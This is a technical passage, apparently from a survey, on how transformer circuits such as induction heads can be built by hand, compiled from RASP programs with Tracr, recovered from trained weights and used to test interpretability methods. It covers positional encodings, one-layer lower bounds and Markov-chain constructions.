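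Rotary encoding, which Llama 3 and Gemma use, is the most common example. It splits each query and key into pairs of dimensions and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Only the difference between the two rotations survives in the score:

$$(R^i q_i)^T (R^j k_j) = q_i^T R^{\,j-i}\, k_j$$

In a rotary model, head 1 of the pointer design could still find the earlier A. But the values aren't rotated, so the value there would contain only "A", which the last position already holds.

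A previous-token head still works, because it needs position only to decide where to attend. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues prove this in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), with a construction much like the rotation above. Every token has the same key $k$ and the same query $R^{-1}k$. A designer can read $k$ from a stream dimension that always equals 1. For a pair that turns by $g$ radians per token, the score is proportional to $\cos(g\,(j-i+1))$, which peaks one position back.

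The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token, so the target's neighbours score 0.54 of the maximum. But the position six tokens before the target scores 0.96, since six radians are nearly a full turn, and slower pairs have to lower its score. Each head in Gemma 7B has 128 pairs. The slower half turn by at most 0.01 radians per token, so each lowers a neighbour's score by at most 0.00005. The fast pairs therefore have to separate the target from its neighbours. Barbero and colleagues found that two heads in Gemma's first layer stood out for using the fast pairs, and one of these was a previous-token head.

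The induction head in layer 2, by contrast, needs little rotation, because rotation interferes with comparing tokens. In S C A B D A, the match is two positions behind the last A. In the fastest pair, a perfect match would score cos 2 = −0.42, below the 0 for no match. In a pair that turns by 0.0001 radians per token, it would keep almost its full score. A designer should therefore use fast pairs for the position search and slow pairs for the token comparison.

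Even slowly rotating pairs become unreliable over long distances. At 0.0001 radians per token, a match 10,000 tokens back scores only 0.54, and one about 31,000 back scores −1. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotary frequency can't attend reliably to a chosen token once the text is long enough. When they trained 2-billion-parameter models with no rotation in the slowest quarter of the pairs, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 4.463 to 4.441 on a Wikipedia dataset and barely changed on a second dataset, from 6.4429 to 6.4422. These results suggest that models don't need the slowest rotations, but they don't test induction heads separately. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia (2025) tested the roles of different frequencies more directly, and could control a transformer's performance on purely positional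 and purely symbolic tasks by changing which frequencies its heads could access.

Other relative schemes add a number to each attention score. T5, a language model from Google, learns one number for each short distance and shares numbers among longer ones. A designer can make a previous-token head just by giving distance 1 a large number.

ALiBi makes this harder because it subtracts an amount proportional to distance from each attention score, which favours a token's own position. Once the text is more than a few tokens long, a head with the steepest slope in an eight-head layer (0.5 per token) and no other preference gives about 39% of its attention to its own position, 24% to the previous one and 15% to the one before that. The layer-1 record is then a blend of these tokens, but the induction head's keys can subtract 0.39 times the current-token block from it, which leaves the previous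 token as the largest part. Its weight is only 0.24, against 0.15 for the token two back, so the induction head needs a much larger β than with an exact record.

### Recovering position from the causal mask

A transformer can work out token positions even if its input doesn't encode them, because the causal mask lets later tokens see more of the text. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* gives weights that do this. The first dimension of every token vector is 1, and the second is 1 for the start token and 0 for all others. A head whose keys are all identical attends equally to the $t$ visible positions, so it averages the second dimension over them and outputs $1/t$. For S C A B D A, where S is the start token, the outputs are 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.167. An MLP can then turn $1/t$ into $t$.

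The proof relies on the general fact that a wide enough MLP can approximate such a function, which Barbero and colleagues consider a practical limitation. The MLP also has to distinguish values of $1/t$ that get very close together. At position 1,000, neighbouring values differ by about one millionth.

The same work shows that later heads can use the recovered positions to add $j - i$ to their scores. This favours the nearest position, as ALiBi does, so by itself it makes a head attend to its own token. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* assumes a mask in its three-layer construction that also hides the receiving position, so the nearest visible position is the previous one.

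The pointer design can't use the position as a plain number $t$, because head 2's score is linear in whatever the key holds, and a linear function of $t$ can't peak in the middle of a text. If the MLP writes sines and cosines of the position instead, the matrices above work unchanged from the next layer on. So the pointer design also works in a rotary model, but it needs an MLP and three layers instead of two.

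Trained models do recover position to some degree. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports results from probes, small models trained to read a quantity from a network's internal vectors. The probes could predict absolute positions from the hidden layers of 1.3-billion-parameter models that had no position encoding. The information appeared over the first few layers, and the paper conjectures that it comes from the causal mask. A successful probe doesn't show that any head copies these positions or uses them as pointers.

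### Smeared keys

The induction head needs a second layer only because its keys must depend on the token before the one it attends to. Olsson and colleagues tested this by building the dependence into attention itself. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes every key with the one before it:

$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

Training sets one number α per head, and the logistic function σ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. The first key stays as it is.

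If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is practically 0, the keys for S C A B D A represent S, S, C, A, B and D, the same records that the previous-token head wrote. A single head that matches its query with these keys and copies the token at the position it attends to therefore makes the same prediction as the two-layer circuit, given the same β and gain. This model has ten dimensions, five for the current token and five for the output, and no position encoding.

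The share has to be well below one half. At 0.5, B's position and both A positions each get half a match, so the head mostly copies A. No choice of key matrix helps, because the same matrix produces both halves of the mixture. With a share of 0.2, B's position scores 0.8 and each A position scores 0.2, and β = 10 puts 99.4% of the attention on B.

Olsson and colleagues trained smeared-key models with one and two layers, along with ordinary models of the same sizes on the same data. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, which shows how much a model gains from a longer text. Ordinary models with two or more layers improve abruptly on this measure early in training, when induction heads form, but the ordinary one-layer model never does. With smeared keys, the one-layer model also improved abruptly, and the two-layer model did so earlier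 than the ordinary two-layer model.

The smearing experiment is better evidence than the comparison between one and two ordinary layers, because smearing adds only one number per head, while a second layer changes many things. It suggests that access to the preceding token was what the one-layer model lacked. But smearing may also help with other patterns that depend on two neighbouring tokens, and Olsson and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about large models from the experiment.

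Later architectures use the same idea. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) mixes each token's keys and values with those of the previous token, using four learned numbers per head that don't have to sum to 1. *Test-time regression* (2025) shows that one layer can recall many stored pairs if a short convolution (a weighted sum over the last few tokens) sets each key to the previous token. *Phase Space Attention* (2026), which proposes another one-layer method, describes the idea as "not new".

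### Telling the designs apart

The table below compares the one-hot-token versions, where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $P$ is the number of position dimensions. The last two rows give the top prediction for S C A B D A after deleting head 1's output at a single position.

| | Previous-token pair | Pointer pair | Smeared keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention layers | 2 | 2 | 1 |
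| Composition | K | Q | none |
| Stream dimensions | $3V + P$ | $2V + 2P$ | $2V$ |
| In the worked examples | 21 | 18 | 10 |
| Where position is needed | scores of head 1 | scores of both heads, values of head 1 | nowhere |
| Head 1's output deleted at B | A, 57% | B, unchanged | no such output |
| Head 1's output deleted at the last A | B, unchanged | A, 57% | no such output |

A rotary version of the previous-token pair can replace the $P$ dimensions with a single constant dimension. The pointer pair saves the most space when the vocabulary is large, because it passes a position rather than a token between the heads.

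Deleting the link between A and B distinguishes the two-layer designs because they store it in different places. A previous-token head writes it at B, before the second A appears, while the pointer exists only at the second A. Replacing the stored content is a stronger test than deleting it. If a researcher overwrites the pointer $p_3$ with $p_1$, the head should attend to position 2 and predict C. The same edit at B's position should have no effect. For smeared keys, the corresponding test sets $\sigma(\alpha)$ to 1, which turns the shift off and makes the head copy A.

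*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) applies this kind of test to trained models that recall the second item of a pair from the first. The researchers corrupted the first item, then restored the original internal vectors at one place at a time to see where the link is stored. In attention models, they found it at the second item, as in the previous-token design. Mamba, an architecture without attention, can also solve the task, using a short convolution to move the information. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had any real success, the convolution in the first layer moved the information to the first item of the next pair, rather than to the second item of the same pair as in the remaining model.

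## What proofs by construction establish

The previous-token pair and the pointer pair both continue S C A B D A with B, although their weights have little in common. Either pair proves that two attention layers are enough for the copying task, but gives no evidence of which mechanism a trained model uses.

A proof by construction needs weights that work on every allowed input. The 21-dimensional circuit provides them only for five tokens and six positions. Turning it into a theorem requires replacing the 5 and the 6 with arbitrary numbers and letting β grow with the length of the text. The general proof in *How Transformers Get Rich* also shows that layer 1 can select a position without comparing tokens, and that layer 2 can compare tokens without using position.

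When a trained model fails at a task, a proof by construction can rule out the architecture as the cause. If a two-layer model can't copy repeated patterns, and its size meets the conditions of the proof, the cause must lie in the data or the training. The proof doesn't imply that training will find the weights it uses.

Proving that an architecture can't compute a function is harder than proving that it can, because the proof has to rule out all possible weights. Comparing the texts A B C D A and C B A D A does this for a single head that has to attend to the right token. The comparison doesn't settle whether a larger one-layer model with many heads could still compute the function.

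### Why a single layer has to be large

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, answer this question. In their version of the task, the model must output the token that came after the most recent earlier copy of the current token, or a special symbol if there is no earlier copy. They prove that a one-layer transformer can do this for all texts of length $n$ only if

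$$h \cdot m \cdot p \;\ge\; c\,n$$

where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the width, $p$ the number of bits of precision, and $c$ a constant that doesn't depend on $n$. The bound holds even with an alphabet of three symbols.

The paper calls the product on the left the size of the model, which differs from the number of parameters. The queries, keys and values can be any functions of a position and its vector, and any function can turn the final vector into the output, without changing the size. Adding an enormous MLP after the attention layer therefore doesn't increase the size, and the bound still applies.

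The proof uses a game from communication theory. Alice has a string of $k$ bits. Bob has a number $i$ from 1 to $k$ and must name Alice's $i$-th bit after a single message from her. Alice doesn't know $i$, so her message needs at least $k$ bits. If it had fewer, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them whenever $i$ was a position where they differ.

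Alice and Bob can play this game with the help of a copying model. Suppose Alice has 1011 and Bob has $i = 3$. They form the text

0 **1** 0 **0** ? **1** 0 **1** ?

in which the bold symbols are Alice's bits. Bob fills the places before them with 0, except that he puts a question mark before the third bit. The text ends with another question mark. The copying rule looks for the earlier question mark and outputs the symbol after it, which is Alice's third bit.

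At the last position, each head computes a weighted average over the whole text. If $w_j$ is the exponential of the score for position $j$, and $v_j$ is the value there, the average is

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{Alice}} w_j v_j + \sum_{\text{others}} w_j v_j}{\sum_{\text{Alice}} w_j + \sum_{\text{others}} w_j}$$

The query always comes from the final question mark. In a one-layer model, the key and value at a position depend only on the symbol there and on the position itself, so Alice can compute her two sums without knowing $i$, and Bob can compute the other two. For each head, she sends him the average of her values ($m$ numbers) and the logarithm of their total weight (one number). Sanford and colleagues show that a few times $p$ bits per number give enough accuracy, so the message has $hmp$ bits, up to a constant factor. The message needs at least $k = (n-1)/2$ bits, so $hmp$ must grow at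 least in proportion to $n$.

This argument fails with a second layer, because layer 1 may have copied Bob's symbols into the vectors at Alice's positions before layer 2 computes its keys. Alice then can't compute her part alone. The previous-token head does this kind of copying when it records the question mark at the bit that follows it.

A two-layer transformer can do the task with a constant number of heads, constant width and precision proportional to $\log n$, as long as the vocabulary has at most $n$ tokens. The required size is about $n$ for one layer and $\log n$ for two.

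A one-layer model can reach the necessary size through width or precision. It can have one dimension for each combination of position and symbol, $3n$ in total, and a head that attends equally to every position. The head's output then records the entire text, and the output function can look up the answer. Alternatively, the model can have one dimension and very precise numbers. If the symbols have the values 0, 1 and 2, and the head multiplies the value at position $j$ by $n \cdot 3^j$, its average is a number whose base-3 digits are the symbols of the text. This number takes about $1.6n$ bits. No real model works this way, but this construction would count as a solution in a theorem that ignored precision.

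The bound is too weak to explain why ordinary one-layer models fail. Take a layer with 12 heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit numbers. At roughly four times 16 bits per number, Alice's message would have about 600,000 bits, so the proof excludes this model only for texts of more than about 1.2 million tokens. Trained one-layer models have trouble with texts of a few hundred tokens. The theorem also applies only to models that are right on every text. (For a related task, Sanford and colleagues point to an existing bound on average-case performance.)

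The same kind of argument works for other tasks. Yang and colleagues mention a similar bound for checking whether brackets are correctly nested. Limits for deeper models are harder to prove, and the known results for following a chain of several copying steps depend on an unproven conjecture about parallel computation.

### Recording the last k tokens with one head

The basic circuit matches only the current token. In a Markov chain of order $k$, the next token depends on the last $k$ tokens, so the induction head must find earlier occurrences of the same $k$ tokens and copy what came next. Adding a first-layer head for each extra token works, but the number of heads then grows with $k$. The best earlier construction with one head per layer, by Rajaraman and colleagues, needed three attention layers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two attention layers with one head each are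 enough for every $k$.

The first head records all $k$ preceding tokens in a single block, with weights proportional to powers of 3:

$$v_n = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^i\, e_{x_{n-i}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^i}$$

Here $e_{x_{n-i}}$ is the one-hot vector of the token $i$ steps back. To produce these weights, the head gives that token a score of $i \ln 3$, plus a very large constant that excludes the current token and everything more than $k$ steps back. The exponential of $i \ln 3$ is $3^i$, so softmax produces the desired proportions.

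Older tokens get more weight. For $k = 2$, the token one step back gets 0.25 and the token two steps back gets 0.75. With the letters a and b, "ba" in reading order becomes 0.25a + 0.75b, and "ab" becomes 0.75a + 0.25b. Every string of $k$ tokens has its own code, so the single block avoids the confusion that arose when a head added two tokens together.

The induction head in layer 2 needs to compare the last $k$ tokens, including the current one, with the $k$ tokens before each candidate position. If it used the raw dot product of the codes, it would make mistakes. Suppose the text ends in "ba":

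| Tokens before the candidate | Code (a, b) | Dot product with "ba" | After dividing by both lengths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ba | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.625 | 1 |
| bb | (0, 1) | 0.75 | 0.949 |
| ab | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| aa | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.316 |

The dot product of "ba" with itself is 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 0.625, but with "bb" it is 0.75. A head that used these scores would copy the token after "bb", and a larger β would only increase the weight on that token. The code for "bb" scores higher because its vector is longer, 1 against 0.79. If each code is divided by its length, the score depends only on the angle between the codes, so it is 1 for a match and less than 1 for everything else.

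Layer normalisation performs this division. It also subtracts the mean, so the construction places each code next to its negative to make the mean zero. Normalising the doubled vector then divides the code by its length, up to a constant. Unlike GPT-2, the construction normalises the output of an MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, so other blocks can't affect the normalisation.

The MLP layers have another job. The first head writes the code $v_n$ of the tokens *before* each position, which serves as the key. The query needs the code $u_n$ of the last $k$ tokens *up to and including* the current one. A second head in layer 1 could compute $u_n$, but the MLP layers can derive it from $v_n$ by removing the oldest token, shifting the weights and adding the current token. For $k = 2$:

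$$u_n = \tfrac14\, e_{x_n} + 3\,v_n - \tfrac94\, e_{x_{n-2}}$$

(The appendix of the paper also divides the middle term by 4, which would be correct only if $v_n$ hadn't already been scaled to sum to 1.)

Suppose the text ends in "aba". At the last position, $v_n$ is the code for "ab", which is (0.75, 0.25). To find the oldest token, the first MLP layer subtracts 0.25 from both entries and sets any negative result to zero. Only the oldest token's entry stays above zero, because its weight is at least 0.75 and the newer token alone contributes only 0.25. The result is (0.5, 0), which normalisation turns into (1, 0), the one-hot vector for a. The formula then gives (0.25, 0) + (2.25, 0.75) − (2.25, 0) = (0.25, 0.75), the code for "ba".

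The rest is close to the basic circuit, with two differences. An extra number in the stream lowers the scores of positions too early in the text to have $k$ predecessors. The output function is also ReLU instead of softmax, so the model's probabilities are the actual frequencies with which each token followed the last $k$ tokens.

"Two layers" refers only to attention layers. Three MLP layers lie between them, or two if the second head normalises its own queries and keys. The comparison with Rajaraman and colleagues is still fair because their three-layer construction also has MLP layers, but the result doesn't show that two attention layers can do this without MLPs.

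*What One Cannot, Two Can* proves a theorem about gradient descent, but only for $k = 1$ and with most of the model starting at suitable weights. Training first adjusts the position scores in layer 1, then a single scale factor in layer 2. Under these assumptions, the loss approaches the best possible value as the text gets longer. The paper also reports the attention of a trained two-layer model on chains of order 3. The first head spread its attention over the last three tokens, with more on the older ones, as in the construction. A designer wouldn't necessarily expect this pattern, so the resemblance is some evidence that training found a similar code. The attention weights don't show whether the MLP layers also matched the construction.

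### Choosing how far back to look

In natural text, the distance between a word and the earlier word it depends on varies. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) study a simple version of this in *Selective Induction Heads*. Each token depends on just one earlier token, $k$ steps back. This distance, called the lag, is fixed within a text but varies between texts. The probabilities of moving from one token to another are the same in all texts, so the model can store them in its weights, but it has to work out the lag from the text itself.

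In a simple example, three letters usually follow the cycle a → b → c → a. The next letter in the cycle has a probability of 0.8, and the other two have 0.1 each. With a lag of 1, a typical text is "abcabc", and with a lag of 2 it might be "aabbcc". After "aabbc", a model that assumes a lag of 1 uses the final c to predict a, while a model that assumes a lag of 2 uses the second b to predict c.

The construction uses three attention layers and no MLPs. In the first, each position attends to the tokens at all possible lags, in proportion to how likely each of them makes the current token. The scores are the logarithms of the stored probabilities, so softmax converts them into shares:

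| Position in "aabbc" | Probability, lag 1 | Probability, lag 2 | Share, lag 1 | Share, lag 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (b) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 (b) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 5 (c) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | | | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The second layer collects the shares from the whole text. Shares for different lags can end up in the same dimension when they come from neighbouring positions, so the layer has one head per lag, and each head reads only every second position (or every third, if there are three lags). In the third layer, each candidate token's score is β times the average share for its lag. With β = 100, the difference of 0.26 between the averages puts practically all the attention on the second b. The output matrix then applies the stored probabilities and predicts c with probability 0.8.

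D'Angelo and colleagues call the last step a selective induction head. A basic induction head follows one fixed rule for where to copy from, whereas this head picks the rule that best fits the text so far.

D'Angelo and colleagues fully prove what their circuit computes, but not that this computation always identifies the right lag. The statistically optimal method weighs lags by how likely each one makes the whole text. The circuit instead adds up normalised shares, because softmax produces them. This works only if the true lag has the highest average share in the long run. The paper proves a version of this condition for two lags and some other special cases, but has only numerical evidence for the general case.

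They also trained three-layer models from scratch on texts of 128 tokens with an alphabet of five. The trained models predicted as well as the construction when the second layer had enough heads. Their attention looked almost the same as the construction's in the first and third layers, and similar but not identical in the second. With only one head in the second layer, trained models did better than the one-head construction, which ignores part of the text. These models evidently combined the shares more efficiently, in a way the researchers couldn't interpret.

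Two-layer models failed with all four combinations of heads tested. This is weaker than an impossibility proof, since other two-layer models or better training might succeed.

### A gradient-descent step in one layer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, give weights with which one attention layer carries out a step of gradient descent, the method that normally trains networks. The input contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ of a linear rule and a new $x$. If a linear model starts with all its weights at zero, one step on the squared error changes its prediction for $x$ to $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^T x)$, where η is the step size. A head without softmax computes the same sum if its scores are the dot products $x_i^T x$ and its values are the $y_i$. The layers that they trained on linear regression matched this construction,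 apart from a rescaling that makes no difference. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the broader claim that GPT models learn from examples in their input by a kind of implicit fine-tuning. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the existence of such weights doesn't imply that training on ordinary text produces them. One of their arguments is that the constructed query and key matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at the width of the language model LLaMA, whose real matrices are much denser. This argument is weak, because rotating the residual stream fills in the zeros without changing what the model computes. Their argument from order is better. A gradient step on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA's predictions changed when they reordered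 the examples. This counts against plain gradient descent, though not against every similar learning rule. Shen and colleagues consider the equivalence an open hypothesis, and *Learning without training* (2025) still describes it as a prominent one, while noting that most work on it for standard transformers has used prompts made up of input-output pairs.

### Infinite scores, exact numbers and wide vectors

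The constructions for Markov chains and selective heads both let a constant in the scores go to infinity, so that softmax gives exactly zero attention to the wrong positions. A large finite constant comes close enough for any fixed length, but it has to grow with the length of the text, as β does in the basic circuit. In the Markov construction, it also has to grow very quickly with $k$.

The reason is that the codes become harder to tell apart. Consider a text of 1,000 tokens that are all b except for an a at the end and another a somewhere earlier. One position matches the last $k$ tokens, and nearly all the others have only b's before them. The table gives the score of these others, where a match scores 1, and the β that would put 99% of the attention on the match:

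| $k$ | Score after only b's | β needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 0.949 | 224 |
| 3 | 0.9965 | about 3,300 |
| 5 | 0.999965 | about 330,000 |
| 10 | 0.9999999994 | about 20 billion |

For $k = 5$, a score stored as a 16-bit number would already round to 1, and no β could separate it from a match. In *What One Cannot, Two Can*, the bound on the distance between two normalised codes shrinks as $3^{-k}$, and the number of bits per parameter has to grow in proportion to $\log T + k$, where $T$ is the length of the text. "Any order" is therefore correct as a statement about depth and the number of heads, but a model with fixed precision can handle only small $k$.

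The width of the Markov construction depends on the vocabulary but not on $k$. With $S$ tokens, the stream needs $6S + 3$ dimensions. That is 33 for five tokens and 301,545 for GPT-2's vocabulary, where the whole model would have more than 800 billion parameters. The selective-head construction grows even faster because its layers append their outputs to the stream instead of adding them. For three lags, five tokens and texts of 128 tokens, the final vector at each position has 2,128 dimensions. D'Angelo and colleagues found that an ordinary trained transformer with 64 dimensions did just as well. It had fewer dimensions than there were positions, so it can't have stored the positions in one-hot form as the construction does.

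Few proofs fix the width in advance. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) do so in *Performance–Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* for a simpler task, adding up earlier tokens in one layer, which resembles the job of the first layer in an induction circuit. When the total width is fixed, more heads select positions more accurately, but each head has fewer dimensions to carry a token. For a sum of the last four tokens, with eight dimensions per token and a total width of 256, their error bound is smallest when each of the four tokens gets eight heads of eight dimensions. The model they trained on this task also did best with that division.

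## Weights written by compilers and by AI agents

The designer of the 21-dimensional copying circuit has to choose an algorithm and then translate it into matrices, but a compiler can do the translation. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a programming language for such algorithms. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

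### Select and aggregate

Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value per position. The variable `tokens` holds the text, and `indices` holds the position numbers, which start at 0. Element-wise operations such as `indices - 1` compute a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP does.

Only `select` and `aggregate` combine information from different positions. The `select` operation compares a sequence of keys with a sequence of queries. It produces a table with a row for each receiving position and a column for each position it might read, and marks the pairs that meet a given condition. For the keys 0, 1, 2, the queries 1, 2, 3 and the condition "key is less than query", the table is

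$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0 \\ 1&1&0 \\ 1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The `aggregate` operation then averages the values in the marked columns of each row. With the values 10, 20 and 30, it returns 10, 15 and 20.

The table corresponds to an attention pattern, and the averaging to what a head does with its values. The correspondence is approximate because each entry in a RASP table either selects a position or doesn't, and softmax only gets close to this when β is large. An empty row also gives 0 in RASP, whereas softmax weights always sum to 1.

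RASP leaves out operations that a transformer can't perform. Whether one position reads another depends only on a pair of values, and the number of steps in a loop can't depend on the input. A RASP program therefore gives an upper limit on the layers and heads that a task needs. Weiss and colleagues' program for checking two kinds of brackets needs two layers and three heads, the same as an earlier hand-built transformer for the task.

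### The copying rule in four lines

In RASP, the induction algorithm takes four lines. The arguments of `select` are the keys, the queries and the condition.

```
shift    = select(indices, indices - 1, ==)
prev_tok = aggregate(shift, tokens)
match    = select(prev_tok, tokens, ==)
next_tok = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

The first two lines are the previous-token head, and the last two are the induction head. For the prompt S C A B D A, they give:

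| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `tokens` | S | C | A | B | D | A |
| `prev_tok` | – | S | C | A | B | D |

The current token at position 5 is A. Only position 3 has A in `prev_tok`, so `match` marks position 3 and `next_tok` is B.

The token at position 2 is also A, so `match` marks position 3 and the program reads the token that the model should predict. This happens because RASP describes encoders, which have no causal mask, as *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) notes in its summary of the language. In a decoder-only transformer, the mask prevents position 2 from attending to position 3.

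Several matches cause a different problem, because RASP treats symbols as numbers and averages them. If B = 2, C = 3 and D = 4, and A was followed once by B and once by D, the average is 3, which is the code for C, even though C never followed A. One-hot vectors avoid this because the average of B and D is then half of each.

### From program to weights

Tracr compiles a program in six steps. For the copying program with tokens S, A, B, C and D and six positions, the steps are roughly as follows.

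1. Tracr builds a graph that connects each operation to the variables it uses.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the text length are fixed, but it may include values that never occur.
3. It translates each operation separately. Element-wise operations become MLPs, which act as lookup tables for categories and as piecewise linear approximations for numbers. A selector becomes a QK matrix, and its `aggregate` becomes an OV matrix.
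4. It assigns each piece to a layer, after everything that the piece depends on.
5. It gives each variable its own block of the residual stream, which no other variable may use anywhere in the network.
6. It merges the heads that share a layer and splits the QK and OV matrices into query, key, value and output matrices.

Tracr allows any condition on a pair of values, so the first selector can compare `indices` with `indices` under the condition "key equals query minus 1". With one-hot positions, the natural QK matrix for this selector is the truth table of its condition, which is the matrix $L$ from the hand-built circuit. For `match`, the truth table is the identity matrix. So the compiled model has essentially the same matrices as the hand-built one, plus a dimension that is always 1, which MLPs use for biases.

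The way the program is written affects the size of the model. If the first line computes `indices - 1` as a separate step, an MLP has to compute it before the previous-token head can run. Tracr's models always start with an attention layer, so the first one is idle, the previous-token head moves to the second attention layer, and the induction head moves to the third. Idle layers are common in compiled models. Lindner and colleagues' main example, which computes the share of x's among the tokens so far, has two attention layers and two MLPs, but the first attention layer and the last MLP are idle.

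Tracr also rejects some valid RASP programs. To match the last two tokens instead of one, a RASP programmer can join two selectors with `and`, but Tracr doesn't support this. Lindner and colleagues explain how to rewrite such programs. One way is to merge two neighbouring tokens into a single value, which takes 25 values for a vocabulary of five tokens and about 2.5 billion for GPT-2's. D'Angelo and colleagues' hand-built circuit needs only two ordinary token blocks to match two tokens, because it adds two scores.

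A compiled model works only up to the length it was compiled for. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) defines a stricter language, RASP-L, for programs that have to work at any length. RASP-L restricts arithmetic on positions, partly because some RASP operations need weights that grow with the length of the text. For example, the weights Tracr uses to count the positions that a selector marks grow in proportion to the length.

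### An induction table inside a language model

Compilers can also embed one trained language model in another. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) trained a small story generator and compiled it into 40 layers added to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a conversational model. The generator predicts one character at a time from the last 16 characters and from eight lookup tables, which they call induction memory. Each table covers contexts of one length, between 2 and 12 characters, and records which character last followed each context.

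This is the copying rule for longer contexts, but it behaves differently from an attention head. Each new entry overwrites the old one, so the table returns only the latest successor, not a mixture. Each table has 2,048 slots, and two different contexts can share a slot. The retrieved characters are only inputs to the generator's trained layers, so they don't determine the prediction on their own.

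Compiling trained weights requires exact arithmetic. Qwen's number format represents every integer up to 256 exactly, but not every larger one. Chawla and Dhiman therefore trained the generator with small integer weights and neurons that are either on or off. Two ReLU units reproduce such a neuron for an integer input $z$ and threshold $\theta$:

$$[z \ge \theta] = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - \theta + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - \theta)$$

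Both terms are 0 below the threshold and differ by exactly 1 at or above it. In the tested runs, the compiled generator produced the same characters as a separate integer version. The restrictions made it a worse predictor than stories260K, a small model that an earlier project ran on a processor compiled into Qwen. The generator needed 1.145 bits per character on unseen stories, against 0.894 for stories260K. However, it used only one token of the host model per character, compared with about 25,000 for stories260K.

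### From weights back to programs

*Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) goes in the opposite direction from Tracr. It describes transformers constrained so that a researcher can translate them into a readable program after training. In one example, which is close to the copying task, the text alternates letters and numbers, and the model has to output the number that followed the current letter earlier. The model learned the algorithm in the four lines above, with one head attending to the previous position and the next matching the letter. This is weaker evidence about ordinary transformers, because the constraints rule out many other solutions.

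*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar architecture, the Discrete Transformer, for tasks with numbers. Its residual stream is a growing list of separate numbers, and each component reads only a few of them. At the start of training, the components read soft mixtures of these numbers, which gradually sharpen into single choices. A program then checks what each head attends to and searches for a formula that fits each MLP. On the task of adding the last two inputs, this recovers $y_t = x_t + x_{t-1}$, and the head that fetches $x_{t-1}$ is a previous-token head.

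The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole numbers. An earlier method for recurrent networks succeeded on 21, but it can't handle the five further tasks with continuous values that Zhang and colleagues tested. The extraction method detects only two kinds of head, one that looks a fixed distance back and one that picks the largest or smallest value in a window. An induction head is neither, so the method would need a third category to extract the copying circuit.

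Zhang and colleagues also showed that the architecture can determine which algorithm a model learns. Their model normally computed the larger of two neighbouring numbers with an MLP. When they trained it without MLPs, it learned an attention head that attends to the larger number and copies it.

Both methods require a special architecture. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, instead trained a network on a large set of compiled examples to recover RASP programs from Tracr's weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its outputs computed the same function as the original. A program that computes the same function in a different way is correct if the researcher wants to know the function, but may not be if they want to know the mechanism.

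### Testing interpretability methods

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) used models compiled with Tracr to test ACDC, a method that removes all of a model's connections except those that matter for its output. One model computed the share of x's in a text and another reversed a list. Their true circuits have 10 and 15 connections, and ACDC recovered both perfectly when it replaced the removed signals with zeros.

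Zero works especially well as a replacement value in compiled models because each variable has its own block, where zero usually means that nothing is there. In a trained model, zero may be a value that never occurs in normal use, and inserting it can disrupt parts of the model unrelated to the removed connection. A perfect result on two small compiled models therefore doesn't imply similar accuracy on GPT-2.

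*TracrBench* (2024) provides 121 compiled models for such tests. It also examined whether language models could write the RASP programs, and found that they did much worse as the programs got harder. *TracrBench* recommends using its models to test methods but not to develop them, because the set is small and Tracr's weights differ greatly from trained ones in sparsity and rank. A method developed on these models might work only on weights that are nearly all zero.

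In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used known mechanisms for the harder test of whether a method can tell that two models use the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. The task was to decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six RASP solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs did little to distinguish the algorithms.

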